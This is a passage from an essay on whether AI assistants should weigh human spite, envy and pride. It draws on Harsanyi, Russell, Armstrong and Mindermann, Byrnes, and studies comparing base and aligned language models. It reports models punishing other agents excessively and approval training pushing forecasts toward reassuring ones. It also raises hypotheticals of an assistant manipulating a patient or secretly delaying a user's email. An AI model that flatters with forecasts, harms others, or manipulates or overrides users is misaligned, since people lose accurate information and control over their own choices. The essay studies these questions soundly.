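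According to Ng, spite should get no weight, for the same reason. A planner who already counts Bob's welfare in full has no reason to count it again because Alice loves him, or to count it less because she hates him. Applying this rule doesn't require anyone to decide which motives are nasty. The rule also gives no weight to the manager's favouritism towards people from his home town, because each applicant's welfare counts once, no matter who likes them.

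Ng reports that by 1995 Harsanyi himself had come to favor excluding all "external" preferences (preferences about what other people get), even altruistic ones. Harsanyi takes the same view in a note in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, although he also insists there that altruistic desires are genuine and that parents who make sacrifices do so mainly for their children's sake.

Ng would count people's feelings about others, which he distinguishes from pure concern. He imagines drawing lots to decide which of two people must die, one with no close friends and the other with many relatives who would grieve. Most of us would hope the second survives, and he thinks we would be right, because grief is suffering like any other. To show that pure concern also exists, he imagines the Devil giving you two seconds to press one of two buttons. One brings you bliss and sends everyone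 else to hell. The other brings you slightly less bliss and puts everyone else somewhere pleasant. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt can't affect you, but most people would surely still press the second button.

The caterer could try a similar test by asking how much she would pay to have her partner humiliated if she were going to forget it immediately. Any amount she would still pay reflects a pure wish for harm, which Ng would ignore. If she would pay more when she could remember it, the extra is for the feeling it would give her.

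His principle seems to let that feeling count, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use it to exclude spite. Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who spoke to a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and a child. He said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. If feelings count, so does the farmer's happiness, though the neighbour's grief must vastly outweigh it. Harsanyi would give the farmer's happiness no weight. Ng accepts that we may have to disregard some such feelings in practice because rewarding them has side effects, which brings him close to Hare.

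How far Ng's objection applies to an AI depends on whom the system works for. A system that allocates hospital beds already counts every patient, so it would count some of them twice if it also counted other people's concern for them. But a personal assistant that pursues only its user's good counts her daughter's welfare only because the user cares about it. Its designers can sensibly give weight to her kindness and none to her spite, as Russell proposes, but they need Harsanyi's moral argument to explain why they treat the two differently, because double counting doesn't explain it.

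### Asking the person instead

Harsanyi and Russell remove a motive because of what it aims at. Designers could instead ask whether the person wants to be moved by it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order desire. A drug addict may crave the drug but wish the craving didn't control him. Under an endorsement rule, an assistant would give the craving no weight because the addict disowns it.

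Harsanyi uses much the same rule to decide what is good for a person. A person's informed preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. If an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he means it by seeking medical help, then quitting is his informed preference, even if he gives in to every urge. If he decides after equally careful reflection to keep using it, Harsanyi accepts that preference too.

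Such a rule can use reflection in two ways, which give different results for revenge. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Harsanyi objects that an addict's own judgement should decide whether a craving is rational, even if the craving survives this procedure. A desire for revenge might also survive it in someone who is ashamed of that desire. Brandt's test would then count the desire as rational, while Harsanyi would go by her shame if it was her considered judgement.

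The endorsement rule also applies to some status-seeking that hurts nobody else. Harsanyi notes that people often take up an activity as a means and come to value it for itself, and that status-seeking can become central to a person's life in this way even though they would want other things if they were better informed. Ng cites a newspaper report about a man in Tianjin who earned a little over 600 yuan a month and spent more than 9,000 on a mobile phone. He half-starved himself for over four months to afford it, then fainted while cycling from house to house to show it to his friends. An assistant using the endorsement rule would have to find out whether he thought the phone was worth it.

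Some proposals for AI rely on endorsement in this way. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested that a person's meta-preferences, her preferences about her own preferences, should help determine how much weight her other preferences get. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. As Russell describes it, a superintelligent system would work out what people collectively really want.

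Russell also discusses meta-preferences, but for a different purpose. He wants machines to learn which processes of change people accept, such as travel, debate or a period of quiet thought, without favouring a particular result. He illustrates the distinction with a woman who says she wants to want less cake. She already prefers a future with less cake but lacks the ability to act on that preference. The same is true of someone who wishes she were less vengeful, so an assistant that ignores her vengeful impulses is helping her do what she already wants.

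### When the person stands by her revenge

The moral rule and the endorsement rule agree about a vengeful woman who wishes that she weren't, and they come apart in other cases.

| Case | Moral rule | Endorsement rule |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to humiliate her partner and is ashamed of it | No weight | No weight |
| She wants to humiliate him and stands by it | No weight | Full weight |
| A man craves cigarettes and wishes he didn't | Full weight | No weight |
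| A woman keeps lending money to her brother and wishes she could stop | Full weight | No weight |

Suppose the caterer knows all the facts, has waited a month, and still thinks that anyone with self-respect would get even with him. In the earlier two-letter example, the harsh letter scored −6 and the firm one 3, without counting his humiliation, which was worth 12 to her. The moral rule gives his humiliation no weight, so the assistant sends the firm letter. The endorsement rule adds the 12, which raises the harsh letter's score to 6, so the assistant sends that one.

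An assistant will rarely be certain that she endorses her revenge. If it multiplies the 12 by the probability that she does, the harsh letter scores higher only when that probability is above 75 per cent. This makes the endorsement rule stricter than it looks, because a few angry messages late at night wouldn't justify that much confidence. But some people would meet the standard, particularly after a grave wrong.

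The caterer might also say that Harsanyi has misunderstood her. She thinks her partner deserves to suffer and that anyone who cared about justice would agree, so she isn't appealing to anyone's goodwill. Hare asks people whether they would permit others to do to them what they propose to do. A consistent avenger can answer that she would permit a partner to humiliate her if she ever cheated him.

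That would show that she is sincere, but sincerity is poor evidence of what he deserves. She has heard only her own side of the story. If her claim is about justice, other people are entitled to examine it, which is why we have courts. An assistant can take her claim seriously by helping her bring it to a court or a mediator, without having to accept her judgment or punish him on her behalf.

Harsanyi recognises only two standards for judging a person's choices: her own informed preferences, and the interests of other people that morality protects. This suggests using the endorsement rule to judge what is good for the caterer, and the moral rule to judge what she may ask others to help her do to her partner. An assistant would give no weight to a motive that failed either test. It would not help her humiliate her partner even if she stood by the wish, and it would not encourage the smoker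 even though his craving harms nobody else.

This seems to be the most defensible version of the middle position, but it makes the assistant refuse more often than either rule would alone. Harsanyi limits the harm from this by distinguishing refusal from force. He says we have no duty to buy an alcoholic another drink, but no right to forcibly stop him from drinking. So an assistant that declined to write the cruel letter would still have no right to hide the client's address from her or secretly delay her own email.

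### Objections to Russell's proposal

The proposal is in tension with Russell's other principles. In his slides, a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. If designers may exclude envy because they think it nasty, they could also exclude a taste for bad television. Harsanyi's two standards offer a limit. He describes a gifted young man who has to choose between becoming a mathematician and a historian. An outsider may tell him that he has misjudged his abilities or the job market, but not that mathematics is the more valuable subject, unless he wants to choose on that basis. Designers who accepted this limit could exclude motives aimed at hurting other people without excluding anyone's tastes. It is less clear that they could exclude pride, which often harms nobody.

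The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such safeguards are necessary. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, he disputes Russell's claim that a robot loyal only to its owner would steal for her or exploit loopholes at other people's expense. Hanson says Russell seems to picture a world where only one person has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, he argues, the other robots will watch for cheating and discourage it, and loyal robots will cause no more trouble than clever human servants do. For the caterer, this would mean that her partner's assistant can look after him.

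That may be true of theft, but it is less convincing for spite, because many spiteful acts are legal. The caterer's lawsuit breaks no rule, so other people's robots would have nothing to report. If the partner is as spiteful as she is, his loyal assistant will spend his money on hurting her just as readily.

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects to treating people as bundles of preferences. She describes someone who refuses a medical treatment out of fear, though he knows it would be good for him. A machine that satisfies preferences might infer that he "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate him into having it. Wright thinks machines should treat people as Kant did, as agents who can act for moral reasons and whose decisions deserve respect even when irrational.

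She doesn't discuss negative altruism, but her criticism applies to it. When the caterer says that her partner deserves exposure, she is giving a reason, which may be good or bad. A system that records it as a caring factor of −0.5 treats a judgement as an appetite. Russell's formula doesn't address this objection. A better human model could represent the caterer's reason, and an assistant could then discuss it with her openly while still refusing to act on her wish, which would be more respectful than working around her.

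Russell himself worries that it may be impossible to distinguish someone who cares a lot about others but is also envious from someone who simply cares a little. He also worries that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, particularly in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others. A planner that gave no weight to rank would choose the higher-income world for every respondent in the Harvard survey about relative income, and the half who preferred to be ahead of others would say it had chosen wrongly. If they were also miserable there, Ng would count their misery, but a planner that gave envy no weight would not.

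A system might also try to change people's motives. In the bargaining game, the client gets 6 from a spiteful stranger and could get 9 from one without spite. An assistant that could talk strangers out of their spite would therefore have a reason to do so, and nothing in its objective would count against it. Russell is tempted by the idea of education that would raise people's caring factors and lower their envy and pride, but he advises "extreme caution" about whether machines should help. He is more comfortable with the possibility that people who deal every day with purely altruistic machines will become less envious on their own.

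## Whether the unwanted motives can be separated from the rest

To give spite no weight, a system must be able to tell which of a person's wants are spiteful. Developers who train a system against revenge or envy must likewise recognise those motives before they can penalise them. Behaviour often reveals too little to identify such motives, and some may share a source with motives most people would want to keep.

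### One act of sabotage, five explanations

Suppose a woman belittles a colleague in a meeting, and that afternoon he deletes the slides she needs for a client the next morning. He may want her to suffer, and deleting the slides is an effective way to make that happen. Or he may want respect, and anger has driven him to do something that will make people respect him less when they find out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that watching him can't settle the question without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes by how much he wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all his reasoning, biases and lapses. Together they produce his behaviour, π:

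*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner leads from one to the other, even if it is only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. Here are five pairs that fit the sabotage:

| What he wants | How he decides | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Her suffering | Sensibly | A better way to hurt her |
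| Respect | Sensibly when calm, badly when angry | Time to cool down, and perhaps an apology from her |
| Her success | By always picking the worst way to achieve it | Doing the opposite of what he chooses |
| To do exactly what he does | By doing it | Nothing, since he already has what he wants |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing, since no outcome is better for him than another |

The last three explanations are absurd, but they fit his behaviour as well as the first two.

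Whether an assistant attributes the sabotage to spite or to wounded pride matters even if it would never help with sabotage. If it attributes the sabotage to spite and gives spite no weight, it will discard the motive and do nothing about the respect he may have wanted. If it attributes the sabotage to wounded pride, it will try to get him an apology, which won't satisfy him if he wants her to suffer.

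Watching him for longer would not settle whether anger was to blame. Even if he leaves her alone on calm days, he might want her to suffer only in the hours after a slight, just as people want food only when they are hungry. The problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce everything the employee does. "He wants nothing and acts by fixed habit" contains that information and almost nothing else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. "He wants respect but errs in anger" also has to specify how much anger distorts his judgement,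 for how long and in which decisions, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd first explanation over this sensible one.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a want from its opposite. We get from the first row of the table to the third by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and adding them barely lengthens the program.

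Parts of this argument are not proven. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with the difficulty people have had in finding a simple theory of human irrationality. But someone who wants to separate the motives would need simplicity to pick out the right explanation reliably, and there is little reason to expect that.

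### Who breaks the tie

People infer each other's motives every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One such assumption might be that wants usually last for weeks while anger fades within hours. If we accept it, the employee's behavior on calm days counts as evidence. If he spends the next month helping his colleague rebuild her slides, we can reasonably conclude that he didn't want her to suffer. Another assumption might be that nobody wants to harm someone for its own sake, but this would decide his case without any evidence about him.

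The engineers who build a system supply some of these assumptions, sometimes without noticing their effect. A common one in inverse reinforcement learning is that people usually choose what is best for them but make random slips. A system built on this assumption cannot represent a mistake that someone makes every time. If the employee loses his temper whenever his colleague slights him, the system will tend to infer that he likes sabotaging her, even if he only has a bad temper.

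If we asked the employee to explain himself, his explanation would be more behaviour for someone to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. A developer in one country may see a loss of self-control where people elsewhere see a man sensibly defending his reputation.

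Language models probably pick up many of the usual assumptions from text in which people explain one another's behavior. That should protect them from the more absurd explanations, but it doesn't make their assumptions neutral, because people tend to describe their own motives generously and their enemies' motives harshly. A model trained mostly on accounts from the employee's friends would learn that he acted out of wounded pride, while one trained mostly on accounts from his colleague's friends would learn that he acted out of malice.

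### Envy, pride and ill will in one number

Even if everyone chooses rationally, Russell's formula leaves a similar problem. It gives Alice's own welfare a weight of 1 + *E* + *P* and Bob's a weight of *C* − *E* − *P*, where *C*, *E* and *P* are her care, envy and pride.

Doubling both weights would leave all her choices the same, so those choices reveal only the ratio between them:

*r* = (*C* − *E* − *P*) / (1 + *E* + *P*)

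That is one number for three unknowns. In the earlier example, *C* was 0.2, *E* was 0.4 and *P* was 0.3, which makes *r* about −0.29. Alice would give up as much as 0.29 units of her own welfare to cost Bob one unit of his. But three very different Alices would do the same:

| Alice's feelings about Bob | *C* | *E* + *P* | Her weight on his welfare once *E* and *P* are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
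| Cares a little, but is envious and proud | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Doesn't care, and is envious and proud | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Loves him as herself, but is extremely envious and proud | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |
| Simply wishes him ill | −0.29 | 0 | −0.29, or 0 if designers remove ill will too |

Russell's machine adds Alice's weight on Bob's welfare to the weight of 1 that Bob gives it himself. The total is 2 if she loves him and 1 if she doesn't care about him. The machine would have to choose between these totals even though Alice behaves the same way in both cases.

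Designers could avoid the problem with a cruder rule that treats any negative *r* as zero. The rule treats all four Alices as selfish. It discards any love Alice has for Bob, but it also stops the machine from harming him to satisfy her, and nobody has to work out why she wanted him harmed. This may be enough for an assistant that only has to avoid helping people hurt each other.

The crude rule doesn't remove envy from someone whose care outweighs it. If *C* is 0.8 and *E* + *P* is 0.5, then *r* is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. A woman with no envy or pride who cares about Bob at 0.2 makes the same choices. Russell worried that a machine could not tell these two people apart.

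Someone might object that envy should matter only when Alice is behind and pride only when she is ahead. We could then observe her in both positions and get two ratios:

- Behind: (*C* − *E*) / (1 + *E*)
- Ahead: (*C* − *P*) / (1 + *P*)

That is an improvement, but there are still three unknowns. If we guess a higher value for her care, we can fit the same choices by raising both her envy and her pride. To separate the three, we would need to measure how much she cares about Bob in a setting where she couldn't compare herself with him.

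### Envy or a sense of unfairness

A list of endorsed values will probably include fairness, so it matters whether a system can distinguish fairness from envy. The best-known economic model of fairness makes this difficult. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt give a person with *x*, facing someone with *y*, the following utility:

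- Behind: *x* − α(*y* − *x*)
- Ahead: *x* − β(*x* − *y*)

The first line is the formula used earlier for a person who minds only being behind, and it has the same form as Russell's envy term. So when someone is behind, we can't tell from his choices about who gets what whether he envies the other person or objects to the inequality.

His choices when he is ahead are more informative. Suppose he has 10 units, the other person has 6, and he can hand over one. If he dislikes inequality, with β at 0.6, giving up the unit raises his utility from 7.6 to 7.8, so he gives it up. If he is proud and values his lead at 0.3 per unit, giving it up lowers his utility from 11.2 to 9.6, so he keeps it.

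But someone may object to being behind and feel nothing about being ahead, which makes α positive and β zero. We could call him envious, or say that he cares about fairness only when he is the one behind. His choices are the same under either description, and it isn't clear that there is any further fact about which is right. Designers who want to keep fairness and delete envy would have to decide for themselves which motive to call his.

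Experiments on intentions help draw a different distinction. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used a bargaining game like the earlier one, with ten points to divide. The proposer chose between two divisions. One was always 8 points for the proposer and 2 for the other player, and the experimenters varied the other.

| What the proposer could have offered instead | Players who refused the 8–2 split |
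|---|---|
| 5 each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the other player | 27% |
| Nothing different | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the other player | 9% |

Every row has the same unequal split, so a dislike of inequality alone can't explain why the refusal rates vary. Many players were evidently responding to the proposer's choice, which suggests retaliation. When the proposer had no real choice, 18 per cent still refused. They had no unkind choice to retaliate against, so they probably disliked being behind or wanted the other player to have less. Crockett and colleagues made a similar comparison between a human trustee and a computer.

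Such experiments can therefore separate revenge from feelings about the outcome, but they can't divide those feelings into envy and fairness. The equivalent test for the employee would be to tell him that his colleague had never meant to belittle him. If he then stops wanting to hurt her, he probably wanted revenge, but if he still can't bear to see her succeed, the slight was not the main reason.

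### One drive behind manners and ambition

Motives can be hard to tell apart, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that some also have the same source. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he proposes that the human brain has an innate drive, which he calls "Approval Reward". It makes us feel good when people we like or admire seem to feel good about us, and bad when they seem to feel bad about us. Imagining their reactions has a weaker effect of the same kind.

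On this account, the same drive makes people seek credit, avoid blame, pursue prestige, follow social norms and punish others. Someone whose friends admire honesty enjoys being honest in front of them, and for the same reason enjoys criticising a liar. Designers who deleted this drive from a machine to remove its wish for prestige would also remove much of its motivation to behave well. They might have more success removing the wish to dominate people through fear, which Byrnes attributes to a separate drive.

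The account also raises a problem for the endorsement rule, under which an assistant ignores motives that people disown. Byrnes thinks that which desires people see as their own depends heavily on what their friends and idols admire. A man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone may regard the reading as an addiction among people who admire solitary walks, and the walking as restlessness among people who admire learning. If Byrnes is right, people disown status-seeking partly because they want approval, so the rule uses one product of the drive to judge another. Their judgement could still be good, but it wouldn't be independent of the motive they disown.

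Spite may be easier to remove than the wish for prestige. In an earlier essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that one brain circuit produces both compassion for people we like and spite towards people we hate. He imagines an internal setting that marks each person as a friend or an enemy. The designers of a brain-like AI could fix this setting at "friend" so that spite never arises. Byrnes doubts that the AI would need spite to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough.

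However, Byrnes thinks a machine that lacked a major human emotion might have trouble understanding people who felt it, because in his theory people read another person's feelings partly by briefly simulating those feelings themselves. He suggests that designers may need to keep spite at a very low level or include it only during training. He has also raised the possibility that adult social emotions are linked, so that deleting envy would damage the rest.

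The proposal to keep spite in a system's model of humans but out of its objective would be harder to carry out if the system could understand spite only by feeling it. The problem would be smaller for a system that learned about spite in another way, such as by reading about it.

Byrnes presents all this as a hypothesis. He calls his specific proposals about social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would mark people as friends or enemies. His theory is still changing. He published a 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* as a preprint in May, and in June he added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

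One reader objected that Approval Reward can't explain how people began to punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so the first person to punish a liar couldn't have expected approval for it.

Byrnes replied that punishment could have begun for other reasons. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and their parents have to choose one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy, gets angry and punishes her. Other people learn from many such quarrels that anger shows what someone cares about. Later, Carol can get angry at a rule-breaker to impress a friend who values the rule.

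The reply is plausible, although Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how Beth comes to count as an enemy. It also complicates any attempt to remove spite, because if norm enforcement grew out of hostility, a group of machines that could never see anyone as an enemy might not develop it in the same way. A single machine living among people could still learn it from them.

Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* explains norms differently, describing a "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms dedicated to learning, obeying and enforcing norms. If people have such a system, designers might be able to keep something like it while removing the desire for prestige. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is closer to Byrnes. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human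 history, and so helped pass norms on. That supports a link between approval and norms, but approval could teach people norms even if a separate drive made them want prestige.

### What would show that a motive can be removed alone

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can sometimes distinguish motives that lead to the same act, even when those motives are opposites. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Her cards are so strong that Bob almost certainly has a weaker hand, but he has been playing with great confidence. If she judges by her cards, she expects to win and is probably after his money. If she judges by his confidence, she expects to lose, and perhaps calls because she wants to flatter him by letting him win.

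If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But we would have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented that. Brains have no such labels, so researchers have to make some assumptions to work out what each pattern of activity stands for.

Interventions would provide better evidence than observation alone. If Byrnes is right, anything that directly weakened people's pleasure in approval should also weaken their attachment to norms, including those they follow in private. A drug or brain injury that ended someone's desire for prestige but left him as honest and considerate as before would count against a single drive. That result might only mean that the desire for prestige is easier to disrupt, so the case would be stronger if another intervention made people less honest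 and considerate but left their desire for prestige intact.

We would learn less from comparing people. If those who care most about status also follow norms most closely, one strong drive may be behind both, or their parents may have insisted that they get high marks and be polite.

Byrnes suggests that researchers start by finding the brain cells that react automatically to signs of another person, such as a face, then trace where their signals go and study each destination. This might locate part of the circuit he proposes. Experiments on animals could then test whether the same mechanism controls affection and hostility, but they would be less useful for separating envy from a sense of fairness.

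Developers can run cleaner tests on an AI, because they can copy it, change one copy and compare the two. If they tried to remove envy, they could check whether the altered copy still objects when two people do the same job and one gets half the pay. They could also check whether it still predicts what an envious colleague will do, and whether envy returns in situations unlike those used in training. If its envy disappeared and everything else stayed the same, that would be good evidence that envy can be removed alone, at least from that system. Someone would still have to decide which answers counted as envy and which as fairness, and people who disagreed about that could also disagree about whether the removal had worked.

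## What a system stops seeing when the motives are trained or filtered out

Developers have already run a rough version of the copy-and-compare test by releasing both a base model and the aligned model made from it, which lets researchers compare how well the two predict people. Approval training rewards responses that people approve of, and people seldom approve of acting out of revenge or envy, so it can filter out these motives even though nobody designed it to target them.

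Developers can also intervene earlier, by filtering the base model's training text. Approval training makes some responses less likely in a model already trained on text about revenge, so what the model seems to lose may still be recoverable. If developers filter out that text, the model has to infer the missing material from the text that remains.

### Predicting players who remember

Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same provider, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value each round. In persuasion, a buyer decided each round whether to believe a seller who profited from every sale. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price and could leave to trade with someone else. The remaining decisions came from 195 people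 who each played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten of Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the history so far, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. If the model gave "accept" 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, and spread the rest over irrelevant words, its prediction of acceptance was 0.6/0.9, or 67 per cent. The model whose predictions correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison. After dropping pairs that rarely gave valid answers or in which both models predicted poorly, they had 235 comparisons from the repeated games. They made the same comparison on games played only once and on choices between lotteries.

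| Setting | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was typically 0.36 higher in bargaining and 0.43 higher in negotiation, but only 0.11 higher in the matrix games. These gaps were wider than those among the smallest models, so increasing model size did not close them over the range tested.

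Asking for realism didn't solve the problem either. In bargaining and negotiation, Shapira and colleagues told both models in each pair to be selfish, and the base models still won 100 to 6. The base models won 102 to 4 when both were told to act as an emotional player, and 105 to 3 when both were asked to predict what a human would do. Prompt format does not explain the result, because base models also won about five to one when both models received identical text.

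The reversal in the last two rows of the table is about as informative as the main result, because if approval training had simply made the aligned models worse at predicting, they should have lost everywhere. Instead, they won 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. They also won in the first round of the repeated games. In bargaining, for instance, they won that round 61 to 32, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

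Shapira and colleagues conclude that this training teaches a model how people ought to behave, which helps it predict what they do as long as they behave that way. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated fairly well (0.62) with game-theoretic solutions, and the aligned models' predictions tracked those solutions more closely than the base models' did. These games are common in textbooks, and people who rate answers presumably like the textbook solution, even when it is betrayal, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That would explain why training for approval moves predictions towards game theory. Once two players have a history, they retaliate, bluff and hold back trust in ways that neither textbook authors nor raters would recommend.

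The formula given earlier for approval training shows how such a shift could affect the caterer. Suppose a base model puts the chance that her partner retaliates against the harsh letter at 70 per cent, and raters score a reassuring forecast two points higher than a grim one. With β at 1, training divides the odds of the grim forecast by about 7.4, which lowers its probability to 24 per cent. An assistant that warns users of any risk above 50 per cent would have warned her before this training but not after. Rewarding accuracy would prevent this, but raters comparing two forecasts about a stranger usually can't find out which one came true.

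Shapira and colleagues showed that aligned models predict people worse than base models do once people have something to respond to. The games don't show that aligned models predict revenge specifically less well. A player who refuses an offer in the fourth round may be retaliating for an insult in the third, or he may be holding out for more. Shapira and colleagues also leave open whether the base models do better at modelling the opponent, using the history or handling unfamiliar sequences of moves.

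The humans also played against language models, not other people. In three of the four kinds of game, the website gave the opponent a name such as Alice without disclosing that it was a model. In the matrix games, the players knew they might be facing a machine. Most players probably reacted roughly as they would to a person, but a model's moves over a few rounds may have provoked them less than a person's would have, and certainly less than a partner who left after six years and took the largest client. All the models had open weights, and the players chose between only two or three options at a time.

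### A rival explanation

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, explains the differences between models and people without mentioning approval at all. People have limited computing power, so they approximate, and their choices differ from the classical solution of a game by some amount, δ. A language model has read the solution and can retrieve it:

human choice = classical solution + δ

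model's choice = classical solution

On this view, more careful prompting won't make a model play a well-known game the way a person does, because the model never makes the effort that produces human mistakes.

Teo's account explains some results well. In beauty contests, where players try to guess a fraction of everyone's average guess, language models come closer to the theoretical answer than people do. But it fits other results badly. Teo's table of fifteen studies includes one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people. The classical solution is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. The same study found the model more generous than people in the dictator game, where the classical solution is to give nothing. A preference for approved behaviour explains both results more easily. Teo's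 account also gives no obvious reason why a base model and its aligned version, trained on the same textbooks, should differ so much in the repeated games.

### Playing egoists and villains

Models also have trouble speaking for people who put themselves first. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay, in which a model reads a character's profile and a scene and then plays the part. The test set has 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The score for faithfulness to the character is:

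*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

A rater scores the severity of each lapse from the character from 1 to 5. *D* is the sum of those severities, *M* is the highest one, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. If the character speaks four times and the rater finds two lapses, with severities of 3 and 1, the final score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 3.3.

Moral paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71, and villains 2.62. The largest drop, 0.43, came where characters start to put their own interests first, and the drop from egoists to villains was only 0.09. This suggests that approval training may not remove cruelty while leaving ordinary ambition alone, because an egoist in this benchmark needn't wish anybody harm.

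The gap between paragons and villains is real but not enormous. One extra minor lapse lowers the score by 0.5 points, so the 0.59-point gap amounts to little more than one such lapse per character. The models did worst with traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", and often replaced scheming with open aggression. A model asked to play the caterer's partner might have him shout at her when the real man would send a friendly note to her landlord.

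Language models did the scoring, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the scoring models also associate villainy with shouting, they will mark a quiet schemer as out of character and accept a shouting one, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one. Or they may score portrayals of villains lower for some unrelated reason. Another language model had assigned the characters their moral levels and traits. The decline did persist when the instructions changed from first to third person, so it doesn't depend on that detail of the prompt.

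Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare the models with their base versions, so the benchmark can't confirm that safety training is the cause. The benchmark also measures how well a model writes villains, and a model that won't write a convincing lie for a villain might still recognise a lie that a user pastes into a chat.

### Models that punish too much

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that most of the models it tested spent points to hurt other agents, which they would rarely do if approval training simply made them kind. The study ran twelve open-weight models through five experiments with known human results, including a public-goods game for groups of four. Each agent received 20 points a round for ten rounds. In one version, it could also spend points to punish another agent,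 which lost three points for each one spent.

Agents bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of runs. Punishment could be rare and still produce that figure, because each run gives four agents ten chances each. If every agent punished in only one round out of twelve, about 97 per cent of runs would still include some punishment. Spending is a better measure of how heavily agents punished. The median was 2.5 points per agent per round, which takes 7.5 points from the others. At that rate, an average agent loses 10 points a round to punishing and being punished, or half its endowment.

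The punishment also didn't have the effect it has among people, who contribute more when free riders can lose money. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. They fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

These agents were playing the game, not predicting people, but researchers use such agents as stand-ins for people. Eight of the eleven models contributed close to human levels in the first round, but none did in the last. As with the aligned models in the repeated games, the resemblance disappeared once the players had a history. The results are also sensitive to the prompt. Swapping the order in which it listed the two actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage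 points, so a single figure for how kind or harsh a model is is not very reliable.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people. In the study, 4,068 simulated participants and 1,159 adults watched someone divide 30 points with another player. Each observer had 10 points and could spend between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. People punished more when the division was more unfair and less when punishing took more points.

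The four models punished more often than people did. Their rate jumped when the division went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high however unfair it became. o3-mini's odds of punishing were about twelve times the human odds, so if a person would punish 30 per cent of the time, o3-mini would punish about 83 per cent of the time. The models also gave less weight to the price of punishing than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more.

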